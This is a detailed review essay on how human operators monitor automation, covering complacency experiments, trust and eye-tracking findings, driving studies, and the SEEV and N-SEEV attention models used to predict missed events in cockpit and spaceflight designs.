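The best interval between looks is ten seconds whether there are seven failures or two, even though every failure carries the same penalty. With only one failure, it is best not to look at all. When a fault has a short deadline, the best interval stays the same as automation improves, rather than gradually lengthening, until checking is no longer worthwhile.

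Neither model is right for all automation. A slow fuel leak that gets worse until someone notices it is closer to the inspection model, and a warning the crew must act on within seconds is closer to the gauge task. Bagheri and Jamieson's way of counting suits an experiment in which the researchers told participants the three tasks were equally important. A designer comparing two real systems would normally care how many failures go uncorrected, and so would want each failure to count equally.

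### What the optimum says about the complacency experiments

In 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues informally watched participants' eyes on video and saw no major differences in scanning between groups. Bagheri and Jamieson later used an eye tracker and found that participants with constant, highly reliable automation went significantly longer between looks at the gauges than any other group. These participants also detected the fewest failures. Their monitoring of the gauges was significantly worse than optimal, while that of the groups with changing reliability did not differ significantly from the optimum.

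By Moray and Inagaki's standard, this looks like complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledge that interpretation but argue against it because the intervals between looks grew during the first three blocks and then shrank. By the eighth block, the group with constant high reliability was monitoring about as efficiently as the others. Other researchers had expected complacency to develop with long use of reliable automation, but here it seemed to decline.

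The group that looked least didn't report significantly more trust than the others, though across participants, higher trust went with longer intervals between looks. This group was also the least confident in its ability to monitor the gauges, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = .06). Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that these participants knew the automation was imperfect, saw few failures and suspected that they were missing some. This might have led them to look more often in later blocks.

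They suggest that reward could also explain the poor monitoring. Finding a failure encourages people to look again, and participants with highly reliable automation had at most two chances per block to find one. To catch the same share of failures, these participants had to look as often as everyone else, but they would find far fewer. On this view, they looked less because looking was rarely rewarded, whether or not they had become overconfident.

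The evidence that the group recovered is fairly weak. Each group had only six participants. The pattern of looking over time did not differ significantly between groups, so the rise and fall in one group could be chance. The trust comparison had a statistical power of 0.3, so it would have missed a real difference of the expected size about 70% of the time. This group's looking improved, but it remained significantly worse than the others at detecting failures.

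Their argument also changes the definition of complacency partway through. Moray and Inagaki's test is whether people look less than they should, and this group did, at least in the early blocks. Whether the shortfall grows or shrinks over time concerns its cause. Someone who monitors too little for half an hour and then corrects it was still complacent for that half hour. The data support the narrower conclusion that long use of reliable automation did not make monitoring steadily worse.

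Bagheri and Jamieson suggest that less reliable automation might sometimes be better, because more frequent failures would reward operators for looking. Their model even implies that an operator could catch almost every malfunction without automation, so they question whether the task needed it. But better monitoring doesn't necessarily leave fewer uncorrected faults. If an operator with the less reliable automation missed 20% of its seven failures per block, 1.4 faults would go uncorrected, the same number as if an operator with the more reliable automation missed 70% of its two.

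### Objections to using an optimum

Moray and Inagaki's standard is hard to apply outside a laboratory. In the gauge task, the researchers choose how often the automation fails, how long each failure lasts and how important each task is. An airline may not know how often a particular mode will fail, and its pilots probably know less. If nobody can calculate the optimum, nobody can show that a pilot who hasn't looked at the airspeed for five minutes fell short of it.

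This is more of a problem for exact standards than for the argument itself. The inspection model's costs change slowly near the optimum, so a rough estimate is often good enough. If every plausible estimate of the failure rate and costs gives a best interval between 10 and 40 seconds, an operator who hasn't looked for five minutes is looking too seldom, while one who waited 30 seconds may or may not be. Researchers can also compare people with the same tasks and failure rates, as Bagheri and Jamieson did with their blocks of equal reliability. This shows who looks less, but not whether those who look more are looking too much.

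The operator bears the workload of checking, but passengers or patients may suffer most of the harm from a missed failure. An operator could therefore check the displays at a rate that is best for them but much too low for everyone else. The formula can calculate the best rate for either, so whoever uses it has to decide whose interests the monitoring should serve.

Some definitions of complacency avoid these calculations by requiring that poor monitoring cause a performance failure, such as a missed fault or a slow response. This makes complacency easier to identify, but whether an operator counts as complacent then depends partly on luck. Two pilots could neglect the same display for the same time, and only the one whose automation failed would count as complacent.

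Instead of using the label, Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper is discussed by Aerossurance, would ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and decided to accept it. In the inspection model, someone who fails to see the risk has underestimated λ or K, while someone who accepts it may have estimated both correctly and still decided that looking wasn't worthwhile.

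An operator who underestimates how often the automation fails needs better information, such as feedback after each failure they miss. An operator who knows the failure rate but is too busy with the joystick to check the gauge needs a lighter workload or a gauge that is easier to see.

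## Whether eye tracking shows less looking as trust rises

Eye-tracking studies have had mixed results on whether people look less at an automated task when they trust the automation more. Lee and Gutzwiller reviewed 22 articles on the question in 2025. About half reported a significant negative relation between trust and looking, and the rest found no significant relation.

This is better evidence for the predicted fall in looking than it may seem. If trust and looking were unrelated, only about one study in 40 would find a significant negative relation by chance, so we would expect fewer than one such result in a set of 22 studies. Unpublished null results could account for some of the excess, but only if there were many. Small studies also miss real effects. If the true correlation were −.3 and every study had 40 participants, only about 47% would find it.

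So a count like Lee and Gutzwiller's could result from the same modest effect in every study, or from a strong effect in half the studies and none in the others. Telling which requires looking more closely at what each experiment varied and which part of the display it measured.

### When the joystick task gets harder

Yusuke Yamani, Tetsuya Sato, Eric Chancey and their colleagues have run a series of experiments in which people steer with a joystick while an imperfect warning system monitors a set of gauges. An early study in the series, Karpinsky and colleagues (2018), tested undergraduates with a warning system that was 70% reliable. When the joystick task was harder, they looked at the gauges less and gave the system lower trust ratings for its performance and process. Looking fell along with trust, although lower trust should have made people check the gauges more.

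Sato and colleagues suspected that participants had simply given the harder task priority. In their 2022 experiment, they doubled the frequency of the disturbance that pushed the target off course, from 0.06 to 0.12 Hz. They also gave each participant a target score based on their tracking error in practice. One group had to track better than in practice, and the other could track worse. The analysis covered 34 people, whose average percent dwell times were as follows:

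| Display | Easier joystick task | Harder joystick task | Joystick-first group | Group allowed to track worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick task | 32% | 46% | 51% | 27% |
| Gauges and warning box | 13% | 11% | 10% | 14% |
| Fuel tanks | 45% | 36% | 31% | 50% |

Trust in the system's performance, on a scale from 5 to 60, averaged 44.2 with the easier joystick task and 41.6 with the harder one. Only the group allowed to track worse showed a drop, from 45.5 to 40.4, while the joystick-first group averaged 42.8 at both difficulty levels.

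These results don't fit very well with Sato and colleagues' suggestion that busy participants trust the system less because they see too little of it. The joystick-first group looked at the gauges less than the other group but did not clearly trust the system less. The harder task also lowered trust in only one group, although its effect on looking did not detectably differ between the two.

Participants' own performance may partly explain this. With the harder joystick task, they took about half a second longer to respond to real warnings and got 9% of them wrong instead of 6%. On the questionnaire, participants rated whether the aid's advice "reliably helps me perform well", so someone doing badly might give the aid a low score regardless of what they had seen it do. This doesn't easily explain the joystick-first group either, unless its members judged themselves mainly on the joystick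 task.

Whether heavy load raises or lowers trust is also in some doubt. An earlier paper from the series is titled *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk* (2020), but in 2022 Sato and colleagues cited its experiment as evidence that heavy load lowers trust only when people perceive high risk.

### How load can reverse the correlation

Load can make trust and looking appear to rise together even if people who trust the automation more always look less. Suppose three people do the gauge task twice, with these invented results:

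| Person | Trust, easy joystick task | Gauge dwell time, easy | Trust, hard joystick task | Gauge dwell time, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 15% | 30 | 9% |
| B | 45 | 13% | 35 | 7% |
| C | 50 | 11% | 40 | 5% |

Within each version of the task, people with more trust look less, and the correlation is −1. But the hard joystick task lowers both trust and looking for everyone, so the correlation across all six points is +.38. A milder effect of load could cancel the negative relation and leave a correlation near zero, which a literature reviewer would count as a null result.

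*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments to measure the correlation between trust and looking directly. People who rated the automation's performance as more trustworthy looked less at the automated gauge task. Their ratings of its process and purpose had no such relation with looking.

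It makes sense that only the performance scale mattered, because SEEV's expectancy term concerns how often the gauges will show something the warning system has missed, and the performance questions come closest to measuring that. The process questions mostly cover whether participants understand the aid and know how to use it, but a person can understand a warning system perfectly and know that it needs constant checking. The purpose scale has only three questions, and the others have five each, so it may also be less precise.

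The choice of questionnaire could account for some of the published null results. In the 2022 experiment, the second trust questionnaire showed no clear effect of load or priority. Its items cover trust more generally, including whether the system is "deceptive" and whether it "has integrity", and they don't suit a display as simple as a coloured box above four gauges. A study that used only this questionnaire could miss a relation that the performance questions would reveal.

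### Trust and looking over time

Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025), in *Automation to Autonomy*, followed 75 people through three sessions of the joystick and gauge tasks. The warning system was again 70% reliable. The researchers described it to some participants as automation and to others as autonomy, to see whether the description affected how trust developed. Under both descriptions, participants came to trust the system's performance more over the sessions and looked at the gauge task less.

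This pattern is consistent with growing trust reducing looking, but other things also change with time. People get better at the tasks and may need fewer looks to read a gauge. They may also learn to notice the red light in peripheral vision, or get tired or bored. If trust rises steadily and looking falls steadily, their session averages will be almost perfectly correlated even if neither affects the other. A better test would be whether the people whose trust rose most also reduced their looking most.

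Sato, Chancey and Yamani suggest that repeated experience can help people match their trust to what the system can do. But the system's reliability did not change, so rising trust improved the match only if people had trusted the system too little at first. A questionnaire score can't show whether they had, because no point on the scale corresponds to a system that is right 70% of the time.

Yamani's *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* describes an experiment by Jackson and colleagues that used a different task, with automation that was either perfect or 70% reliable. Trust grew during the experiment only when the automation was perfect. Yamani also acknowledges that error rates of about 30% in the group's earlier experiments were unrealistically high. People have good reason to keep checking a system that is wrong that often, so these experiments may understate how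 much looking falls when automation rarely fails.

In 2026, Yamani and colleagues reanalyzed data from one of Sato's experiments, so their result is not an independent test. Participants with more trust in the automation's performance moved their gaze less predictably. As with dwell time, the relation held only for this kind of trust.

This is hard to reconcile with a simple shift of attention away from the gauges. If someone divides their looking 45%, 40% and 15% among the joystick, the fuel tanks and the gauges, their stationary entropy is 1.46 bits. If they cut the gauges to 5% and split the other 95% equally between the joystick and the fuel tanks, it falls to 1.24 bits. Looking less at an area that already gets few looks usually makes a scan more predictable. A trusting person could still have higher entropy if they divided the rest of their looking more evenly.

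Task load could also explain a link between trust and unpredictable gaze. Cui and colleagues found that a harder joystick task made scanning more predictable, and in the 2022 experiment a harder joystick task lowered trust. Mixing easy and hard conditions could therefore make trust and unpredictable gaze rise together even if neither affected the other. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* notes that attempts to infer trust from the location and pattern of eye movements have given inconsistent results.

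### Three displays with different reliability

If operators adjust where they look based on how often automation fails, they should look most at the least reliable display. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 participants monitor three automated displays at once, under both high and low workload. The displays were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable.

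The three displays were wrong 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. If expectancy were proportional to these rates and the displays were otherwise identical, the multiplicative version of SEEV would predict that they receive 60%, 30% and 10% of participants' looking. The square-root rule from the inspection model gives 47%, 33% and 19%. But participants divided their looking about equally among the three throughout the experiment.

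Foroughi and colleagues take this as support for "system-wide trust", meaning that people form one level of trust for the whole set of displays instead of a separate one for each. That may be right, but equal looking has other possible explanations. Participants may not have worked out which display was worst. They failed to detect misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms, and they couldn't learn from failures they hadn't noticed. Or they may have known which was worst and still found it easier to check the displays in turn.

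The result is also consistent with SEEV if expectancy is estimated from bandwidth and the three displays changed equally often, because the model would then predict equal looking. It does count against the idea that people adjust expectancy separately for each display according to its reliability.

Detection hardly varied with reliability, as one would expect from equal looking, but higher workload made it worse.

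### Automation that fails only twice

A later experiment from the same group used far more reliable automation. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023) asked 73 people to monitor three automated search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made two errors in that time, one miss and one false alarm.

Only 34% of participants caught the miss, while 67% caught the false alarm. Participants who caught the false alarm had a more complex scan in the two minutes around it than those who didn't. Those who detected the failures also looked at the centre feed for longer and moved their gaze to it significantly more often.

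Complex scanning could be a result of detecting the failure as well as a cause. The two-minute period was centred on the failure, so half of it came afterwards, and someone who notices that the automation has just made a mistake will probably start looking around more. Comparing scans from only the minute before the failure would avoid this problem.

Foroughi and colleagues also found that trust rose among participants who didn't detect the failures and fell among those who did. This makes a negative correlation between trust and looking weak evidence that trust reduces looking. Suppose everyone starts with the same trust, but some people happen to look more than others. Those who look more catch the failures and lose some trust, while those who look less miss them and come to trust the automation more. By the end, high trust goes with little looking, even though trust had no effect on where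 anyone looked.

Sato and colleagues proposed that looking less lowers trust, whereas here it would tend to raise trust. Both could be true, because the experiments showed people different things. The 2022 warning system never missed a fault, and a red light accompanied every false alarm. Participants therefore knew about its mistakes even if they rarely looked at the gauges between warnings, and extra looking would mostly have shown them that the system was working. When automation fails silently, people have to look to find out. Measuring trust before a block would help separate the effect of trust on looking from the effect of looking on trust, because that earlier trust can't result from looking during the block.

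Reliability can also affect monitoring without changing trust. In *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance* (2018), people did the NASA tasks in three 30-minute trials with automation that was 50% or 90% reliable. They monitored worse with the more reliable automation, but trust appeared to make little difference. The experiment measured performance rather than gaze, so it can't show whether people looked less.

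Jackson and colleagues' experiment suggests the same. They distinguished two kinds of dependence on automation, agreeing with it when it gives a signal and agreeing with it when it gives none. Automation errors reduced both. According to Yamani, trust helped explain the effect on the first kind but not the second. Not checking the gauges while the warning box is green resembles the second kind, so the effect of reliability on checking may not depend on how much trust people report.

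### Drivers who watch the road, a tablet or a film

Driving studies have found negative, positive and no relation between trust and monitoring, sometimes in the same experiment. In *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, 35 people did a visually demanding side task while a simulated car drove itself. Drivers with more trust in the automation checked on the driving less often. *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* compared high-trust and low-trust drivers who could watch videos. The low-trust group more often scanned the areas relevant to driving, and the high-trust group spent more time on the videos.

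The low-trust drivers also reported a heavier workload and had larger pupils, a possible sign of mental effort, in the first stage of the experiment. They may have been more nervous in general, which could explain both their low trust ratings and their frequent checks of the road.

Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026) gave drivers no side task in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*. Thirty-four people sat in a real Peugeot 308 facing a 180-degree screen. The simulated car drove itself for part of the route and sometimes prompted the driver to take control. A tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming hazards, whether automated driving was available and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. At the end, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

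With the automation on, people spent about 1.6 times as large a share of their time looking at the tablet as they did when driving manually, and about a third as large a share looking at the speedometer. Time spent looking through the windscreen did not change significantly. SEEV would predict the fall in speedometer looking if the display becomes less relevant once the car controls its own speed, and the fall needn't involve trust.

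Differences in trust between drivers had less effect. Trust had no significant relation with time spent looking through the windscreen or at the speedometer in any mode. During automated driving, more trusting drivers took longer to first look at the central mirror (p = .023), but they did not spend significantly less time looking at it overall. Cai and colleagues conclude that trusting drivers paid less attention to both the mirror and the speedometer, but their figures do not fully support this.

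Most of the significant results concerned the tablet. During handover, one of the two transitions between manual and automated driving, drivers with more trust generally looked at the tablet for longer. During automated driving, the fitted curve was almost a symmetrical U, with drivers one standard deviation above or below average trust looking at the tablet more than drivers with average trust. Perhaps the trusting drivers used the tablet as their source of information while the wary ones were checking up on the car, but an eye tracker would record the same thing for both.

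The evidence for these patterns is fairly thin. Cai and colleagues tested nearly 80 coefficients, and eight were significant at the usual threshold, when chance alone would produce about four. Seven of the eight were for the tablet, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although many of the tests overlap. A related conference paper by Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025), *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, also reports more looking at in-vehicle displays with higher trust. It has the same design and number of participants and probably describes the same drivers, so it shouldn't count as a second finding.

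The side task may explain why trust was related to monitoring in the first two studies but hardly at all in this one. Drivers with a film to watch can turn to it when they decide the road needs less attention. Cai's drivers had little else to do, so even those with the most trust had little reason to look away from the road.

### Which display the researchers measured

These results are less contradictory once the raw data, the automated cue and the other tasks are separated. Shares of looking time have to add up to 100%, so if trust takes time away from one display, it must add time somewhere else. In the earlier example with three displays, the multiplicative version of SEEV predicts all of these changes from a single drop in the gauge's expectancy:

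| Area | Predicted share before and after trust grows | Closest evidence from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gauge | 27% to 8% | Low-trust drivers scanned driving areas more |
| Alert panel | 13% to 17% | Trusting drivers looked longer at the tablet during handover |
| Manual task | 60% to 75% | High-trust drivers spent more time on videos |

The match is loose, since watching a film differs from doing a manual task, as does a tablet full of information from a warning light. Still, more looking at the tablet is not evidence against the prediction that people look less at the raw data. It could even be part of the same shift, if drivers who trust the car read the tablet's information about the road instead of checking the road themselves.

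This also makes gaze a risky measure of trust. A researcher who interpreted drivers' long looks at the tablet during handover as distrust would label the most trusting drivers as distrustful.

Combining areas can hide the effect. Suppose that as trust grows, an operator's looking at the gauges falls from 10% to 7% and their looking at the warning box rises from 3% to 6%. A researcher who drew one area around both would record 13% each time and report no relation between trust and looking, even though the operator looks at the gauges 30% less. Sato and colleagues used a combined area in 2022, so any negative correlation they found with it may understate how much trust reduces looking at the gauges.

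Researchers could check this without new participants by redrawing the areas of interest on old recordings. The warning box sits directly above the gauges, so the eye tracker would have to be accurate enough to distinguish looks at the two.

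## Predicting which events will be missed

Checking a gauge less often does harm only when something goes wrong there and the operator notices too late. SEEV predicts how operators divide their looking among displays over the long run, so it can't predict how often they will notice a problem too late. N-SEEV adds an event to the simulated scan and measures how long the eye takes to reach it.

### How the simulation works

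Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2010), in *Identification of Pilot Performance Parameters for Human Performance Models of Off-Nominal Events*, describe the steps in a run:

1. SEEV steers the simulated eye among the areas of interest.
2. An event appears, such as a light coming on. It has a bandwidth and a value of its own, and the software calculates its salience by comparing pictures of the display before and after the change.
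3. The event now competes with everything else for the next look. It is less likely to attract the eye if it is far from the current point of gaze.
4. The software counts the fixations until the eye lands on the event.

The same event may take one fixation to find in one run and thirty in another, partly because the eye starts from a different place. The researchers therefore repeat the run 1,000 times to get a distribution of noticing times. They count the event as missed in any run where the eye has not reached it by a chosen cut-off time.

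A simplified version shows how the miss rate behaves. If every fixation has the same chance p of landing on the event, and the cut-off comes after n fixations, then

miss rate = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an operator has a 6% chance of noticing an event on each fixation, and the event counts as missed after 15 fixations, the miss rate is 40%. Halving the chance to 3% raises the miss rate to 63%. In N-SEEV, the chance changes from one fixation to the next because the eye moves nearer to the event or farther from it.

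Despite its name, this version of N-SEEV has no separate term for effort. Gore and colleagues left it out because the weaker pull of distant events has a similar effect, and because pilots in earlier simulations had not been very reluctant to make long eye movements. A "field of view" setting controls how quickly an event's pull weakens with distance. Modellers can narrow it to represent stress or a heavy mental workload.

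### Settings chosen to fit an experiment

Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004) tested how well people notice changes in simulated autopilot mode labels, varying the display's clutter and layout and the salience of the changes. In *NT-SEEV*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2009) report that the model reproduced the differences in noticing time and accuracy between these conditions with correlations above .95.

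The researchers ran N-SEEV repeatedly to find the settings that best matched the data behind these correlations, so the correlations do not show that it can predict new results. The best match came from two fixations per second and a cut-off of 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm reason beyond the fit for choosing 7.5 seconds.

The cut-off has some independent support from research on change blindness, the failure to notice visible changes. People who haven't noticed a change within 5 to 10 seconds will probably miss it. But the predicted miss rate varies widely across this range. If operators have a 6% chance of noticing an event on each fixation, the miss rate is 54% with a 5-second cut-off and 29% with a 10-second one.

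In a real cockpit, pilots may only be late to notice an event that the model counts as missed. Wickens and colleagues had hoped to use accident reports as data, but found that in nearly all the relevant ones the pilots eventually detected the problem. Whether the delay matters depends on how long the crew has to act.

### A test on 25 flight-simulator studies

For a harder test, Wickens and colleagues looked for studies in which pilots in a realistic simulator faced an unexpected event, such as an engine failure or another aircraft on the runway. They found 34 such studies and could use 25. They pooled the events across studies, so larger studies counted for more. On average, pilots missed 32% of the events.

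The researchers called the first or only unexpected event in an experiment a "black swan" and any later one a "gray swan", because a pilot who has seen one failure may suspect that another is coming. They used the model to predict how much worse pilots would be at noticing an event if it was a black swan rather than a gray one, if it happened inside the cockpit rather than outside, and if they were flying with a highway-in-the-sky display. This display draws the planned route as a path to follow, and it can hold the pilot's attention inside the cockpit.

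They represented the event as a grey circle appearing on a cockpit layout with 15 areas, and ran each condition 1,000 times. In the simulation, the highway display cut the share of looking that went outside from 20% to 10%, close to the share in an earlier eye-tracking study. The predicted and observed miss rates were as follows:

| Event | Predicted misses | Observed misses |
|---|---|---|
| Outside, wholly unexpected | 39% | 50% |
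| Outside, somewhat unexpected | 29% | 23% |
| Outside, wholly unexpected, with highway display | 41% | 55% |
| Outside, wholly unexpected, without highway display | 28% | 33% |
| Inside, somewhat unexpected | 48% | 41% |

Wickens and colleagues report a correlation of .73 between predicted and observed rates across six conditions. Every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the observed rate, and four were within 7. The table has only five rows because the second is used in two comparisons. Counting it once lowers the correlation to .67. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since the threshold is .81 for six points and .88 for five.

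The size of the errors is more informative. Over the six conditions, the model was off by an average of about 8 percentage points. Guessing the overall average of 32% every time would be off by an average of 11.5 points, and by 23 points in the worst case, so the model did better than a simple guess, but not by a large margin. The 1,000 runs reduce the random error in the simulation to about three points, but they can't correct a wrong assumption about pilots.

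The test was also not fully independent of the data. Gore and colleagues tried cut-offs of 15 and 20 fixations and kept 15 partly because it fit the pooled data better. For somewhat unexpected events outside, they first tried a bandwidth of 0.1, which gave a miss rate of 34%, then settled on 0.2, which gave 29%, closer to the observed 23%. In *Predicting Pilot Performance in Off-Nominal Conditions*, a shorter account of the work, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) call the method "postdictive", meaning that they already had the results the model was supposed to predict.

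The choice of comparisons probably helped the model too. These are the observed miss rates for location and surprise:

| | Wholly unexpected | Somewhat unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Outside | 50% | 23% |
| Inside | 41% | 41% |

The researchers tested the effect of surprise only on outside events and the effect of location only on somewhat unexpected ones. Surprise made no difference inside the cockpit, and pilots missed wholly unexpected events slightly more often outside than inside, though not significantly. N-SEEV would have trouble reproducing the first result, because lowering an event's bandwidth should always make it harder to notice, and the second, because the inside location was harder for the simulated eye to reach. Wickens and colleagues argue that large, reliable effects are a more demanding target, but a model that always predicts that surprise makes events harder to notice also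 needs testing where pilots showed no such effect.

The test is also limited as evidence about monitoring automation, because it shows how well N-SEEV predicts missed events in a largely manual cockpit. The modeller assumed that most of the data came from light aircraft without much automation, and so gave the autopilot's mode labels and control panels no bandwidth and no value.

### Why the model understated the cost of surprise

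Wickens and colleagues represented a completely unexpected event by setting its bandwidth to zero. The simulated eye still spent about 3% of its time on the event's location, compared with 4.5% when the bandwidth was 0.2. This is possible because N-SEEV adds expectancy and value instead of multiplying them.

If routine scanning directed 3% of fixations to the grey circle's location, about 63% of events would still be unnoticed after 15 fixations. The model predicted that only 39% would be missed, so the circle's appearance must have attracted the eye in many of the runs where routine scanning would have missed it.

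Pilots missed 50% of wholly unexpected events and 23% of somewhat unexpected ones, a difference of 27 percentage points, but the model predicted a difference of only 10. One of two possible reasons Wickens and colleagues give is that more of the wholly unexpected events came from flights with the highway display, which raises the miss rate by itself. On flights without the display, pilots missed 33% of wholly unexpected events, 10 points above the rate for somewhat unexpected ones, as the model predicted. This supports their explanation, but the comparison is rough because the 23% may include a few flights with the display.

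The other possible reason is that a first failure differs in kind from later ones, because it shows the pilot that a failure can happen. N-SEEV represents this change as a small step on a linear scale, from 0 to 0.2. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's prospect theory, by contrast, the step from impossible to barely possible affects people more than an equal step between larger probabilities. Wickens and colleagues say a similar curve would have improved the model's fit. If they are right, an operator who has never seen the automation fail may be much worse at noticing a failure than one who has seen it fail once, even if both know the same failure rate.

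Assumptions about the other displays changed the predictions about as much as surprise did. For a wholly unexpected event outside, the model predicted 39% misses when the modeller assumed that the attitude indicator needed a lot of attention, and 28% when the modeller assumed it needed less. With the higher attention demand, the model predicted 29% misses for a somewhat unexpected event.

Later laboratory work gives better evidence on how expectancy and salience combine. In *Great expectations* (2013), participants did a manual tracking task while watching for alerts at the edges of their view. They missed more alerts in places where alerts were unlikely, and clutter and distance increased misses more in those places. The simplified formula gives the same pattern. If clutter lowers the chance of a look by 3 percentage points per fixation, misses over 15 fixations rise from 21% to 34% when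 the chance starts at 10%, and from 46% to 74% when it starts at 5%.

Steelman, McCarley and Wickens point out in *Modeling the control of attention in visual workspaces* that guidelines for warning design emphasise salient alerts, but whether people notice an alert also depends on their tasks and on what else is on the display. Steelman and McCarley report that SEEV and its extension predicted performance well in tests where people monitored displays, with and without other tasks.

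### What the researchers say the test leaves open

Wickens and colleagues list five limits of the 2009 test:

- All the data came from simulators, since deliberately exposing pilots to failures in flight is difficult and unsafe.
- The researchers picked the six conditions on purpose, because they had plenty of data and showed strong effects.
- Studies within a condition differed from one another, so one group of settings could not match them all.
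- Some comparisons mixed two causes, as when highway displays were more common among the wholly unexpected events.
- The staged events may not represent the ones that pilots meet in real flying.

Gore and colleagues acknowledge that critics could object to the number of adjustable settings, but reply that each has a basis in attention research and that most stayed fixed after the earlier calibration. However, one analyst, Wickens, chose the bandwidths and values for the displays, guessing at some of them. The team did not have time to check how much the predictions would change if those guesses were wrong.

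### Testing a cockpit before anyone builds it

Designers want these predictions most when they cannot test pilots, for example because a new cockpit exists only as a drawing or a procedure is not yet in use. They can use NASA's MIDAS simulation to find problems at this stage, before they pay for a flight simulator.

MIDAS also models some of what happens after the simulated pilot looks at something. According to Gore and colleagues, an instrument goes from undetected to detected to comprehended, depending on how long the pilot looks and how visible it is. Objects outside have four stages: undetected, detected, recognised and identified. In poor visibility, the pilot may detect an aircraft on the ground but be unable to recognise the airline's logo on its tail, even after a long look. N-SEEV, by contrast, assumes that anyone who looks at an event notices it.

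For NextGen, the US programme to modernise air traffic, the researchers ran N-SEEV on its own. They based many of the settings on those that had matched pilots' scanning in the automated Boeing 747. One proposal would make pilots responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft, using a traffic display in the cockpit. Gore and colleagues predicted how often a single pilot would miss a wholly unexpected event outside:

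| Situation | Predicted misses |
|---|---|
| Light traffic | 50% |
| Heavy traffic | 55% |
| Heavy traffic, poor visibility | 62% |
| Heavy traffic, poor visibility, engine failure | 64% |
| The same, with a narrower field of view to represent mental workload | 83% |

In the journal article, Wickens and colleagues predict a miss rate of 52% for this procedure and 83% when the pilot also has to deal with an engine failure. In the table, the extra displays the pilot must check account for only two points of the increase. The largest part, 19 points, comes from assuming that hard thinking halves the field of view. Gore and colleagues found the result plausible, but they had no miss rates from pilots in this situation to compare it with.

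They also modelled landings on closely spaced parallel runways, in which the pilot has to watch a special display of the neighbouring aircraft. The model predicted that pilots would miss 29% of events beside the navigation display and 58% of those beside the engine display. The placement of alerts therefore matters, because a crew busy with the neighbouring aircraft may not see a subtle engine warning a short distance away.

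Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2012) made a more encouraging prediction about a similar change of responsibility. They predicted that pilots would detect a blunder by the aircraft ahead sooner if pilots, rather than controllers, had to keep aircraft apart during the descent and landing. Pilots would also look at the navigation display more and have a heavier workload. This is compatible with the less encouraging prediction, because looking at the navigation display more can help pilots notice traffic problems while making them slower to notice anything else.

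Two pilots should miss fewer events than one, but Gore and colleagues warn against calculating the crew's miss rate as if the pilots scanned independently, because procedures give them different monitoring jobs. Under that assumption, if each pilot missed 52% of events, the crew would miss 27%. But if both are watching the traffic display, the second pilot may add little protection against missing an event outside.

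Average noticing time is a poor guide for comparing designs with this model. Across the 33 conditions, it ranged only from about 2.3 to 3.2 seconds, while the miss rate ranged from 14% to 83%. The condition with 83% misses had one of the shortest averages, 2.5 seconds. The average leaves out misses, so it describes only the events the eye reached quickly.

The researchers also varied the type of event. On the attitude indicator, they predicted that a pilot would miss a dull change 22% of the time, an amber or red alert 18% of the time, and a disappearance 60% of the time. Change-blindness research supports the prediction that people miss disappearances more often than appearances, which is a good reason not to signal a fault by turning a light off. The researchers were puzzled that amber and red had the same miss rate, because they had given red a higher weight.

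They call the NextGen figures "only predictions". Sebok and Wickens (2013) note more generally, in *Review of Pilot Performance and Pilot-Automation Interaction Models in Support of Nextgen*, that a successful test of one model supports others built the same way but does not validate them. Only 25% of the pilot-modelling efforts they rated included experiments with people to provide data for comparison. Nearly 40% relied on checks such as asking experts whether the results seemed sensible.

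Designers also use SEEV without simulating an event. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report sUAS Performance Results from Phase I* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) scored six drones' control screens and named the Flyability Elios 2 and the Skydio X2D best in class. It reported no eye-tracking data to support the ranking. Each screen's total included everything on it, so screens with more to look at gained points. If the report had counted only the six visual targets that all the drones showed, the Lumenier Nighthawk V3 would have come first, with 4.13 against 4.07 for the Elios 2 and 3.99 for the Skydio.

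### Tools for predicting how people cope when automation fails

Sebok, Wickens and their colleagues also built N-SEEV into three design tools for NASA. The tools draw on a pattern that Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found by pooling 16 experiments, in which routine performance improves when automation does more of the work, but people cope worse when the automation fails.

The Automation Design Advisor Tool assesses flight management systems, the computers that help pilots plan and fly a route. A designer enters the layout of the displays and controls, and the tool flags likely problems, including mode changes that pilots may not notice. In a validation test, five raters used the tool to score three systems. A commercial system with known faults came last, a newer one came second, and one that human factors specialists designed to fix such faults came first.

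The researchers expected this order, but the comparison is a weak test. Random scores would give the same order one time in six, and the winning design came from specialists who probably followed many of the principles built into the tool. The validation also didn't measure whether pilots notice more mode changes with the designs that scored well.

The second tool, MIDAS-FAST, bears most directly on whether automation reduces checking. It covers a robotic arm like the one on the International Space Station. The operator can steer the arm by hand, follow a recommended path on a display, or let an autopilot move it. The model predicts that as the automation does more, people will look less at the displays that would reveal a wrong movement. This is because the arm moves more smoothly under automatic control, which lowers the bandwidth, and the operator is less likely to expect a failure.

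In an experiment with 36 highly trained participants, more automation improved routine control but made failures harder to detect and manage. The model's predictions correlated at .97 with how well people responded to failures across the three conditions. This comparison is better evidence than expert ratings because it uses data from people dealing with a failure. But with only three points, a correlation of .97 is not statistically significant, and many models that put the conditions in the right order would do about as well.

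The third tool, S-PRINT, predicts how astronauts will cope when automation fails while they are doing several tasks. Participants moved the robotic arm while watching a system that controlled the air in a simulated cabin. An automated aid normally diagnosed faults in the air system and recommended repairs, but at the end of the experiment it unexpectedly gave no help.

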